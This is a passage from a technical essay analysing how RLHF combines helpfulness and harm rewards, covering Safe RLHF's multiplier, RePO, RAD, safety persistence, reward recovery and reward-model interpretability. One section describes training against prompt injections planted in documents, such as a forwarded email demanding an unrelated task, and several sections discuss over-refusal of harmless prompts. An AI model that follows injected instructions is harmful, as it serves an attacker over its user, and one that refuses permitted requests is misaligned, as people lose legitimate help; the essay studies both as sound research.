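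The policy never receives λ, the weight on harm, as an input. At any point in training, the same λ applies to every prompt in the batch, so the policy can't learn to be careful when λ is high and relaxed when it is low. It can learn to respond differently to requests for a recipe and for a poison, but only because the cost model scores the responses differently.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

Safe RLHF divides the combined update by 1 + λ, so reward gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost gets λ/(1 + λ). These weights always add up to 1, which stops a large λ from producing enormous updates. The KL penalty needs special handling, because otherwise the division would shrink it as λ grew. Dai and colleagues take half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. The combination is then

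(R − λC − (1 + λ)(β/2) · KL) / (1 + λ) = (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · KL,

and the KL coefficient stays at β/2 whatever λ does. With their β of 0.1, that is 0.05.

In the two-cue example, complying has a reward of 1 on every prompt and a cost of 3 on harmful ones. With β = 2, the KL coefficient is 1, and the best comply-logit is 1/(1 + λ) on harmless prompts and (1 − 3λ)/(1 + λ) on harmful ones.

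| λ | Weights on reward / cost | Compliance, harmless | Compliance, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 62% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 56% | 12% |
| 9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 52% | 7% |

Raising λ from 1 to 3 cuts compliance on harmful prompts from 27% to 12%, as intended, but also cuts it on harmless prompts from 62% to 56%, although answering those does no harm. This second drop occurs because helpfulness now has half as much weight against the same KL penalty, so the policy moves back towards the reference policy's 50%. Without dividing by 1 + λ, changing λ would not affect compliance on harmless prompts at the optimum. Scaling the update can therefore cause some over-refusal, or at least some loss of helpfulness, even without any error about which requests are dangerous.

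The shared version of the policy still has one parameter for each component. The parameter b is the weighted helpfulness margin, 1/(1 + λ), and w is the weighted safety margin, −3λ/(1 + λ). Safe RLHF is like the plain sum in this respect, except that changing λ rescales both parameters.

### Clipping in the paper and in code

In the Safe RLHF paper, the reward and the cost have separate PPO losses, each with its own clipping, and the algorithm then combines the losses. Two code libraries instead combine the advantages before clipping. OmniSafe's source code (2023) computes one advantage, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), and leaves the clipping to ordinary PPO. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the same combination. OmniSafe's documentation describes a third version, which clips the reward term but not the cost term and then divides by 1 + λ. Both libraries are general-purpose tools for constrained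 reinforcement learning, so their code doesn't establish which version trained the Safe RLHF models.

The difference can be large. Suppose λ is 1, the clipping range ε is 0.1 (the value Dai and colleagues used), and a response has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. Suppose also that earlier steps on the same batch have made the response 30% more likely.

| Procedure | Effect on the response |
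|---|---|
| Combine, then clip | less likely (combined advantage −0.5) |
| Clip reward only | less likely, with three times the force (−1.5) |
| Clip each loss, as the paper's formula is printed | no change |

The last row looks like a flaw in the printed formula. PPO's clipping is designed for a quantity that training is meant to raise, but the formula applies it unchanged to cost, which training is meant to lower. As a result, a harmful response that has already become too likely gets no correction, and one that has already become much less likely keeps being pushed down without limit. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping avoids the problem, because the cost has already been subtracted.

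Each of the three versions ends in a single update to the same parameters, so even separate losses don't reserve any part of the network for the cost model.

### The saddle-point argument

Suppose training reaches a point where neither of the alternating updates changes anything. The multiplier has then settled at some value λ*, and PPO would also leave the policy unchanged in a run with λ fixed at λ* throughout. If the policy is the best one for that weight, the two updates have reached a saddle point, where no other policy scores higher at λ* and the policy's average cost produces no change in λ.

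For the ideal objective with a KL penalty, each weight has exactly one best policy, so a developer who knew λ* in advance could have trained on a fixed weighted sum and reached the same distribution over responses. In the two-cue example, suppose average cost must not exceed 0.18. At λ = 1 it is 0.40, so λ rises to about 3, where 12% compliance on harmful prompts brings the average down to the limit. The finished policy is the one in the λ = 3 row of the table, and it is impossible to tell from that policy whether λ changed during training.

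(The division by 1 + λ complicates this slightly. Relative to a point of reward, the KL penalty grows as λ grows, so the resting point is not exactly the saddle point of a problem with one constant KL penalty. This affects where λ settles, but the finished policy is still optimal for one fixed weight.)

The equivalence is standard in constrained reinforcement learning. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it for fixed multipliers and add that the right value is usually hard to find without solving the problem first. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies it directly, finding a single multiplier by solving a one-dimensional convex problem on a small calibration set, then scoring responses with that fixed weight. When the model samples several complete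 responses and keeps the best-scoring one, that multiplier corresponds to the solution of the average-cost problem.

While λ is still changing, though, the updates contain information that a fixed sum would lose. In Safe RLHF's terms, the detailed and cautious responses from the discussion of equal totals have rewards of 2 and 0 and costs of 1 and −1. Both have a total of 1 at λ = 1, but at λ = 3 the detailed response has a total of −1 and the cautious one has 3. No reward model with fixed scores could produce both updates, and someone who recorded the totals at two values of λ could solve for the reward and the cost separately. The objection that the split into components is arbitrary therefore fails for the training run as a whole. It applies again to the finished policy if training converges, since only the final weight then matters.

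Any lasting effect of a changing λ must therefore come from the path that training took. In the two-cue policy, the starting value of λ changes that path. In the shared version, compliance on harmless prompts rises from the first step if λ starts at 0.5, but dips first if λ starts at 1, as it did under the plain sum. Both runs end at the same b and w once λ settles. A language model has far more parameters, and many settings of them give the same behaviour, so different paths could in principle lead to different internal organisation, with more or less sharing between harmless and harmful prompts. Safe RLHF has no results on whether this happens.

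### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues report a comparison that seems to contradict the saddle-point argument. They trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with those of the starting model. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better on balance, but their improvements were smaller than Safe RLHF's. By the saddle-point argument, a changing weight can only end where some fixed weight would, so at least one fixed weight should have matched Safe RLHF.

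The seven weights on cost may be too few, since none lies between 2 and 5, where Safe RLHF's λ could have settled. A missing weight could explain a somewhat better compromise between two neighbouring runs, but not a model that beat both of them on both average cost and reward after the KL penalty. For fully trained policies, a larger weight on cost never raises either measure, so a run at 1.5 would land between the runs at 1 and 2 on both.

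The scaling of the fixed runs may matter more. The paper writes their reward without the division by 1 + ν. If those runs kept β at 0.1, their KL penalty matched Safe RLHF's only at a weight of 1. At a weight of 100, Safe RLHF's penalty would be about 50 times as strong relative to the reward. Safe RLHF also adds a supervised loss on ordinary instruction-following examples, with a coefficient of 8 in the first round, to keep the model from losing its general skills. Without the division, a weight of 100 makes the reinforcement learning term about a hundred times as large, which leaves the supervised loss with little influence. Some of the damage at high weights could have come from this scaling rather than from the emphasis on safety. The scaling can't explain all of the results, because its effect is small or absent at weights of 1 and 2.

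The remaining difference is most likely due to finite training. The first round made three passes through its prompts, and λ or the policy may not have settled by the end. A run that starts with a heavy penalty and relaxes it once the policy is safe can reach a good compromise sooner than a run with a constant penalty, even if both would eventually reach the same one. GPT-4's judgements also differ from the reward and cost scores used in training, and small differences between runs could easily show up in those judgements.

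Spoor and colleagues made a more careful comparison, on simulated robots rather than language models. They trained policies with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ, from 0.1 to 10, on each of eight tasks. They compared the best fixed value for each cost limit with two ways of updating λ. One was gradient ascent, the additive rule given by OmniSafe. The other was PID control, which also adjusts λ for the size of the current violation and how fast cost is rising. The table gives return, then cost, for the four navigation tasks at a cost limit of 25, averaged over ten runs.

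| Task | Best fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

On the Button task, the best fixed weight used only 14.1 of the 25 units of cost it was allowed and earned a lower return than PID control, which used nearly all of them. On Push, the best fixed weight exceeded the limit. So even a much finer grid than that of Dai and colleagues can miss the target, and a rule that keeps adjusting λ can beat every fixed weight tested even if an untested one could do as well. However, PID control exceeded a stricter limit of 10 on three of the four tasks, while gradient ascent met it on all four, and Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is best across tasks and limits.

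These results make it believable that Safe RLHF has a practical advantage over fixed weights. Developers don't have to search for the right weight when λ changes during training, and a short training run can achieve more. But the results give no reason to think that the resulting policy contains a kind of safety component that a policy trained on a well-chosen fixed sum would lack.

### Three rounds of training

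Dai and colleagues applied the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and called the results Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful on the evaluation prompts and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Elo scores, which summarise how often one model beats another in direct comparisons, rose as follows from Alpaca to Beaver-v3:

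| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |
| Humans | +363.86 | +237.98 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 means about 80%.

Much else changed between rounds besides λ. For each round, the researchers collected new preference data from the latest model and trained a new reward model and a new cost model on it. The reference policy also changed, because each round penalised drift from the previous round's finished model rather than from Alpaca. From the second round on, the researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that broke it to the prompt set. The gains are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but we can't tell from them how much the changing weight contributed.

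In the third round, the multiplier worked as designed. The model was already safe enough by then, and training mostly raised helpfulness while harm stayed about the same. A fixed weight would have kept rewarding reductions in harm just as strongly.

In the attacks, Beaver-v1 refused a question about murder weapons but gave harmful information while explaining its refusal. Dai and colleagues describe such answers as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both more helpful and less harmful. These answers do not necessarily show the two rewards acting side by side, because a model that had learned the opening words of a refusal better than the reason for it would produce the same text. By Beaver-v3, the refusal no longer included the harmful information. Beaver-v1 also failed when a discriminatory question was phrased as a request for a Python program, though it gave no harmful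 answer when asked the same question directly, so its refusals at that stage evidently depended on the form of the request as well as the harm.

### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

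The safe answer compensates for the harmful one through the multiplier, λ. At any given λ, the harmful answer still loses 5λ points however safe the other one is. But a low average cost makes J_C negative, which lowers λ and shrinks the penalty for the harmful answer. The cost score makes this worse because it keeps falling even when extra caution makes little practical difference. By the cost model's estimate, lowering a response's cost from −3 to −10 reduces its chance of being harmful from 5% to about 0.005%, yet this offsets 7 points of cost elsewhere. Making harmless answers even more cautious can therefore reduce the penalty for dangerous ones.

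Peng and colleagues tested this by starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average-cost constraint did not improve safety further, but training with their own method, RePO (Rectified Policy Optimization), reduced the number of unsafe responses.

RePO replaces the cost with max(C, 0), so a safe response has zero cost and can't offset the cost of other responses. In each batch, it updates safe responses on helpfulness alone and unsafe ones on the weighted combination of reward and cost. This brings back a gate much like Llama 2's threshold, except that an unsafe response still gets some credit for being helpful. The penalty weight rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, up to a cap, and never falls. In the two-cue example, the division by 1 + λ would apply only to harmful answers,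 so a larger λ would no longer lower compliance on harmless prompts at the optimum.

| Model | Average cost | Share with cost at or below 0 | Share GPT-4 judged safe | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | |
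| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B shows the compensation clearly. Its average cost is far below zero, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe. GPT-4 and the cost model judged different mixes of prompts, so the two shares are not directly comparable. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the max(C, 0) step, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it did. A penalty that never decreases also puts more total pressure on harm, and RePO's average costs are lower too. On Alpaca, the Safe RLHF entry is its developers' released model, not a matched run.

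RePO also affects the saddle-point argument, because it applies the limit to every response. Peng and colleagues point out that the mathematical guarantee behind ordinary multipliers is likely to fail in that case, so their λ is a growing penalty and not a true Lagrange multiplier. With a KL penalty, no finite λ brings the probability of a harmful response to exactly zero if the reference policy sometimes gives it. The policy therefore only approaches the strict limit as λ grows, and the cap on λ determines how close it gets.

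Most later work keeps some form of aggregate limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its constraint, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. We can then be more certain that average harm is low, but a low average can still include harmful answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, which fits the view that changing λ is a convenience.

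Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, look at the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the policy's costs and the reference policy's costs into two lists, each from lowest to highest, and compares them position by position. The aim is to make the policy's costs lower than the reference policy's at every position, including the highest. They report that RAD was more harmless than Safe RLHF, including on attack prompts unlike those in training, and about as helpful.

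RAD's limit is looser than this aim. It adds up the improvements at each position and ignores any positions that got worse. If the reference policy's costs are −10 and 5 and the trained policy's are −20 and 8, the first position has improved by 10 and the second counts as zero. The average improvement is 5, and the policy can pass even though its worst answer has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues allow extra weight on the highest costs, and putting all the weight on the second position would make this policy fail. The lists also pool all prompts, so a new harmful answer to one prompt can replace an old harmful answer to another.

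The plain average-cost constraint is also still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) trains a language model under a limit on expected cost, scores harm with a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, and adds an upper bound on the multiplier. Training this way still puts the same weight on harm for every prompt, and safe answers can still lower that weight.

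## Behavioural evidence that reward components survive training

However the rewards are combined, researchers can look for each component's effect on the trained policy's behaviour. They can remove one component, train again, and check whether only the matching behaviour changes. They can train on one objective and then another, and measure how much of the earlier effect remains. They can also estimate from the policy's choices how strongly each component influences them.

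### Removing one term from a reward

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of a reward one at a time in *Identify, Classify, Act*. They trained models to work with outside documents that contain instructions, some useful and some prompt injections, which an attacker plants to hijack the model. In one example, a forwarded email contains a request to attach the current vendor agreement and an inserted demand for the antonym of "love". The model should attach the agreement and ignore the inserted demand.

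A separate judge model decides whether a response followed each instruction. The reward is

R = B − λH + αS,

where B is the number of useful instructions followed, H is the number of injections followed, and S is a score for the format of the response. For Qwen3-4B, the main model in these tests, λ was 1 and α was 0.5. The policy trained with GRPO on emails, programming documentation, medical guidance and collections of evidence. Its rate of rejecting injections rose from 67.2% to 91.2%, and its rate of following useful instructions rose from 72.5% to 89.5%.

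Removing the term for useful instructions pushed the policy towards over-refusal, and removing the penalty for injections pushed it towards over-compliance. Without the format score, the policy still rejected nearly as many injections but became much less useful. Removing the judge's signal, which the paper counts as a fourth component, caused the largest loss of safety.

The first two results follow from the formula. The table gives the reward, excluding the format score, for each possible response to a document with one useful instruction and one injection.

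| Response | Full reward | No term for useful instructions | No penalty for injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the useful instruction only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows both | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Follows the injection only | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A policy that ignores every instruction ties for the highest reward if the term for useful instructions is removed, and so does a policy that follows every instruction if the penalty is removed. When a document contains both kinds of instruction, the full reward gives the same total for ignoring both as for following both, so the policy can learn the difference between these two mistakes only from documents that contain one kind.

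A related experiment varied the training data. Training only on documents without useful instructions keeps B at zero, which also removes a component from the reward, although it probably changes the supervised examples too.

| Training data | Injections rejected | Useful instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Injections only | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| Useful instructions only | 65.8% | 94.6% |
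| Both, but never in the same document | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Both, including in the same document | 91.2% | 89.5% |

Training on each kind of data improved the behaviour it targeted by more than 20 points and changed the other by less than 3. The paper claims that training on injections alone "destroys benign compliance", but the model followed useful instructions slightly more often than before training, and only missed the improvement that the other data would have brought. The policy also did worse when no document contained both kinds of instruction, perhaps because it could then learn to trust or distrust a whole document without judging each instruction.

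These results show that both components affected the policy. This is not guaranteed, since in the mathematics runs in the opening section, the total reward rose while accuracy collapsed. But removing a component means training a new policy on a new total, so the results can't show how the policy trained on the full reward is organised. In the two-cue example, removing the helpfulness reward lowers compliance on harmless prompts from 73% to 50%, and removing the safety reward raises compliance on harmful prompts from 12% to 73%. These figures are exactly the same for the shared and separate versions of the policy.

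The experiment shows that both kinds of instruction have to affect the total reward. It doesn't show that the reward has to be split into parts, as Shi and colleagues conclude, because a single judge that produced the same totals would have led to the same updates. The reward also built on a distinction that the model had already practised. In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, the model imitated reasoning written by GPT-5.4 that sorted instructions into beneficial, harmful and merely contextual.

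Behavioural inheritance also requires the policy to respond to harm and not just to suspicious words, which caused some of Llama 2-Chat's false refusals. One test used 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The trained model handled 88.8% correctly, compared with 93.2% for the original model and 72.8% for SecAlign, an earlier defence against injections. The trained model's accuracy fell from 93.8% with one such word to 84.1% with three, but the original model's fell from 96.5% to 89.4%, so most of this sensitivity predated training.

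Both behaviours also partly carried over to unfamiliar documents. After training on emails alone, the model rejected 82.1% of injections in the other three kinds of document and followed 80.0% of useful instructions. On those documents, the original model averaged about 66% and 72%, and the fully trained model about 91% and 89%. So training on emails alone produced roughly two-thirds of the improvement in rejecting injections and about half of the improvement in following useful instructions.

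### Training on safety and helpfulness in turn

If a component is a stable part of the policy, later training on something else might leave it in place. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated software tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if handled carelessly. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient without giving the amount. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

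Plaut used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. DPO has its own β, which limits drift from a reference model as the KL penalty does. The pairs came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks, with one set ranked by safety and another by helpfulness. Plaut trained four models on 72 of the tasks and tested them on the other 72. The tests were scored by a different evaluator model from the one that ranked the training pairs, to check that the trained models hadn't just learned one evaluator's quirks.

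Let S stand for training on safety alone, H for training on helpfulness alone, and S,H for safety first and helpfulness second. The persistence of safety is

[Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)].

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For example, if the safety scores were 1.0 after H, 2.5 after S and 2.2 after S,H, the persistence would be 0.8. The persistence of helpfulness is the same measure with the two objectives swapped.

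| Model | Safety persistence (β = 0.05 / 0.1) | Helpfulness persistence (β = 0.05 / 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 / 0.89 | −0.10 / −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 / 1.05 | −0.12 / 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.04 |

On average, 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training, while safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. The 95% confidence intervals for the average share of the helpfulness gain that survived include zero at both values of β.

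Plaut rejects regularisation towards the reference model as the explanation for why safety lasted, even though the reference in the second stage was the safety-trained model. The first stage had the same kind of regularisation, towards the original model, and still changed behaviour far more than the second did. Regularisation also worked in the same way when helpfulness was trained first, yet the helpfulness gain disappeared, so it can't explain why only safety lasted.

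A more mundane explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. If it had no effect, the S,H model would be identical to the S model, giving a safety persistence of 1. Training on helpfulness and then safety would also produce the S model, giving a helpfulness persistence of 0. The measured values are fairly close to these. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general, but hasn't ruled it out. It did raise helpfulness and lower safety, but safety training changed both by much more in the opposite direction.

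The order of training may not have mattered much. Across all training configurations, safety gains and helpfulness losses were roughly linearly related (R² = 0.77). If both orders had ended at the same point on such a line, the two persistence values would add up to 1. The averages add up to 0.95 and 0.88. On this reading, safety training had the larger effect whether it came first or second, and the word "persistence" may overstate how much the result reflects a property of safety.

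Training on two rewards in sequence also differs from training on their sum. The two methods would produce the same policy if training reached the optimum, because each stage would contribute its own factor to the product formula for that optimum. Real training stops short of it, and the second stage uses no data about the first objective, so nothing corrects any loss of performance on that objective, whereas both components of a summed reward affect every update.

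Plaut's joint training comes closer to a summed reward, because it ranked pairs by the average of the two scores. Its models fell on the same line as the others. The two scores had almost no correlation in the training data (R² = 0.01), and some responses did well on both, for example by looking up the missing information before acting, so the result wasn't due to safe responses usually being unhelpful. The models may have mainly learned how readily to act rather than stop and ask, which affects both scores. If so, they are a poor example of inheriting two components. However, the joint datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective, so there may have been too little training data.

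Earlier research on chat models, which Plaut reviews, generally found that safety training was fragile and that further training, even on harmless data, could weaken refusals. Plaut's results come from one benchmark and one training method, and they concern careless actions more than harmful requests, so they don't settle how long refusals last in a model like Llama 2-Chat.

### Recovering a reward from behaviour

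Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour. A researcher could therefore train a model on a known reward, apply this method to the model's responses, and check whether it recovers the same reward.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward for avoiding toxic language from the outputs of models trained on it. They used PPO to train two language models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, and paired non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from the originals. They then fitted a new reward model to score the non-toxic text higher by a set margin. It classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. Training the 70M model on the recovered reward reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.38% to 6.15%, similar to the 6.71%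 achieved with the original reward.

Much of the accuracy came from the pairs themselves, because a classifier can learn to recognise toxicity from any collection of toxic and non-toxic text. The policy made some difference, since accuracy for the 70M model fell to 50% when the original reinforcement learning had gone badly. Eight reward models found for the 70M policy classified text about equally well but assigned quite different scores, with some mostly penalising toxic text and others mostly rewarding non-toxic text.

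*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) deals with this ambiguity more openly by estimating a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one, and checks that the distribution narrows as data is added. Its experiments cover toxicity and helpfulness separately. The reward it estimates depends only on the response and not on the prompt, so that reward could not represent a gate like Llama 2's. More data would narrow down the total reward but would not determine how it splits into components, for the reason given in the discussion of the two-cue policy.

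Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recovered rewards from larger models. They trained Llama 2 7B on each of five known reward models. For each prompt, a new network then learned to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also included four responses from the original model. The network's scores ranked responses much as the true reward model did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The lowest correlation was for ArmoRM, which combines several objectives into one score. So the total from a reward with several components can be recovered fairly well, but this experiment did not recover the separate objectives.

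Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward in another way, using a sparse autoencoder to express it as a sum of feature contributions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. In a model that refused too often, 19 features, covering stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases, made unusually large contributions to the reward on examples of excessive caution. When the researchers trained the model further with a penalty on these features, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

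This is good evidence that over-refusal can change separately from justified refusal in a policy's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the original reward components, because the features belong to the network that recovered the reward, not to the policy. The researchers also needed a set of overcautious examples to find the features, and they changed the policy by retraining it.

*IR³* and the two earlier studies each work with one total reward at a time. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) is closer to estimating several components, since it uses models of human cognition to study how language models trade off values. It suggests such models as another benchmark for learned reward functions. This is a different task from recovering the helpfulness and safety scores that trained a particular policy.

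### A direct test

When both reward models are available, a researcher can score new responses with each and measure how well the two scores explain training's effect on the probability of each response. The components then don't have to be recovered from behaviour alone.

Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt, and let

D = log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

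D is positive if training raised the probability of y₁ by a larger factor than that of y₂. At the optimum under a KL penalty, βD equals the difference between the two total rewards, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out, because the constant for each prompt cancels. The test is then to fit

D = aΔh + bΔs

over many pairs of responses that were not part of the training, where Δh and Δs are the differences in helpfulness and safety scores. Each combination rule predicts different coefficients. For the gate, h and s here are the logits of the two scores, and the table ignores whitening.

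| Rule | a (helpfulness) | b (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁/β on every prompt | w₂/β on every prompt |
| Llama 2's gate, tagged prompts | 0 | 1/β |
| Llama 2's gate, untagged prompts, both responses above the threshold | 1/β | 0 |
| Product | average safety score of the pair / β | average helpfulness score of the pair / β |

If the coefficients a and b are both clearly positive on new responses, the policy's choices vary with each component in the right direction, as behavioural inheritance requires. If b is near zero everywhere, the safety reward had little lasting effect on those choices. If the coefficients differ between recipes and chemistry, even though the reward used the same weights for both, that would suggest the policy learned separate habits for different topics. However, the test assumes a particular split of the total reward into components, and any other split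 of the same total would also give constant coefficients.

The choice of prompts determines whether a researcher can distinguish a gate from a weighted sum. In the two-cue example with a gate, the optimal comply-logit is 1 on harmless prompts and −3 on harmful ones. Constant coefficients of a = 1 and b = 4/3 fit both values exactly, so the gate would look like a sum with extra weight on safety. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to add harmful prompts on which complying earns a different helpfulness reward. If that reward were 2 points, the same coefficients would predict a comply-logit of −2, while the gate would keep it at −3.

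Nobody seems to have published this regression for a policy trained with two reward components, although such a study could easily exist under another name. Beigi and colleagues had most of what this regression requires. The reward they recovered for the ArmoRM policy estimates the log ratio between the trained and original models, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. A natural next step would be to regress it on ArmoRM's separate objective scores.

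A few practical problems would make the results harder to interpret. Training usually stops well before the optimum, so the coefficients would probably be much smaller than the table's predictions, and their ratio and stability would be more informative than their size. If helpful responses are also usually safe, as the overlap between Llama 2's two reward models suggests, a and b will be hard to separate. Small changes in token probability add up over long responses, so length should be a third variable in the fit. The reference model also has to be the one used in the KL penalty. With an earlier model, the coefficients would include the effects of supervised training as well as those of the reward.

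Safe RLHF would be a good first test case, because its reward and cost models are separate and its rule for combining them has no gate. With cost in place of safety, the fit is D = aΔR + bΔC, and the ratio −b/a should equal the final value of λ on every kind of prompt. The training log records λ, so the researchers could compare the weight on harm inferred from the policy's behaviour with the weight used in training.

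## Evidence from inside trained networks

The proposed regression uses only response probabilities, so it could not distinguish the shared and separate versions of the two-cue policy. Researchers have to examine and change a network's internal activity to tell such versions apart.

### How researchers look for a component

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list, and a direction is a weighted combination of positions.

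Researchers usually start by comparing two sets of text that differ in one respect, such as harmful and harmless requests, and looking for neurons or directions whose activity differs between them. They can also run the same text through a model before and after training and look for the neurons whose activity changed most. They then alter the chosen activity to see whether behaviour changes. Ablation sets the activity to zero, patching replaces it with activity recorded from another model or input, and steering pushes it along a direction. If behaviour changes much more than it does after the same intervention on random neurons, the chosen neurons probably influence that behaviour.

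In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained probes, which are small predictors, to estimate the training feedback from a fine-tuned model's activations. In their assistant task, the preferred response was the one that was more helpful and harmless, so the feedback was a single combined signal. These probes can show that information about the feedback is present, but not whether the two objectives have separate representations. Without an intervention, they also can't show whether the model uses that information.

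### Two objectives in one reward model

The most direct study of helpfulness and harmlessness inside networks concerns reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used six small pretrained models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one separately on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, and both, all from the public preference dataset HH-RLHF. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models.

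None of these models is a policy, and the study trained no policy on their scores. The results therefore concern whether two objectives get mixed before policy training begins. Developers who use two separate scorers, as in Llama 2 and Safe RLHF, avoid at least some of this mixing, and a policy trained on the combined scores could be organised quite differently from a mixed reward model.

The mixed models were less accurate than the specialists on held-out comparisons of the kind they had trained on. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the mixed model and the average of the two specialists fell from about 6 points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion, which suggests that limited capacity causes some of the interference. The GPT-2 models don't follow this pattern. Their gap was largest for the largest model, but the mixed version of that model also varied far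 more between seeds than any other.

Tanwar and Atanasova measured how much of the specialists' behaviour joint training preserved. Their measure, behavioural retention, is the share of test items scored correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also scored correctly. Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. Retention was high for ordinary instruction-following (0.958 on one test) and for refusing offensive requests (0.872), but only about 0.24 on a test where the worse response answers a similar but different instruction.

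These averages are hard to interpret because zero is not the natural baseline for retention. On a test with two responses per item, a mixed model that guessed at random would retain half of the specialists' correct answers. A retention of 1 would require the mixed model to answer correctly every item that either specialist got right, which neither specialist could do.

The specialists' results show how demanding that standard is. XSTest contains dangerous prompts, which a model should refuse, and harmless prompts with alarming words, which it should answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model preferred the correct response.

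| Reward model | Dangerous prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The harmlessness models almost always preferred refusals and the helpfulness models almost always preferred answers, so each type averages close to 50% across the two columns, while the mixed models average 75%. On this test, joint training taught the models to distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones, which neither objective had done alone, although Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise what joint training lost. If a policy learns in a similar way, its ability to switch between refusing and answering may come from combining the components rather than from either one.

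### Removing the neurons for one objective

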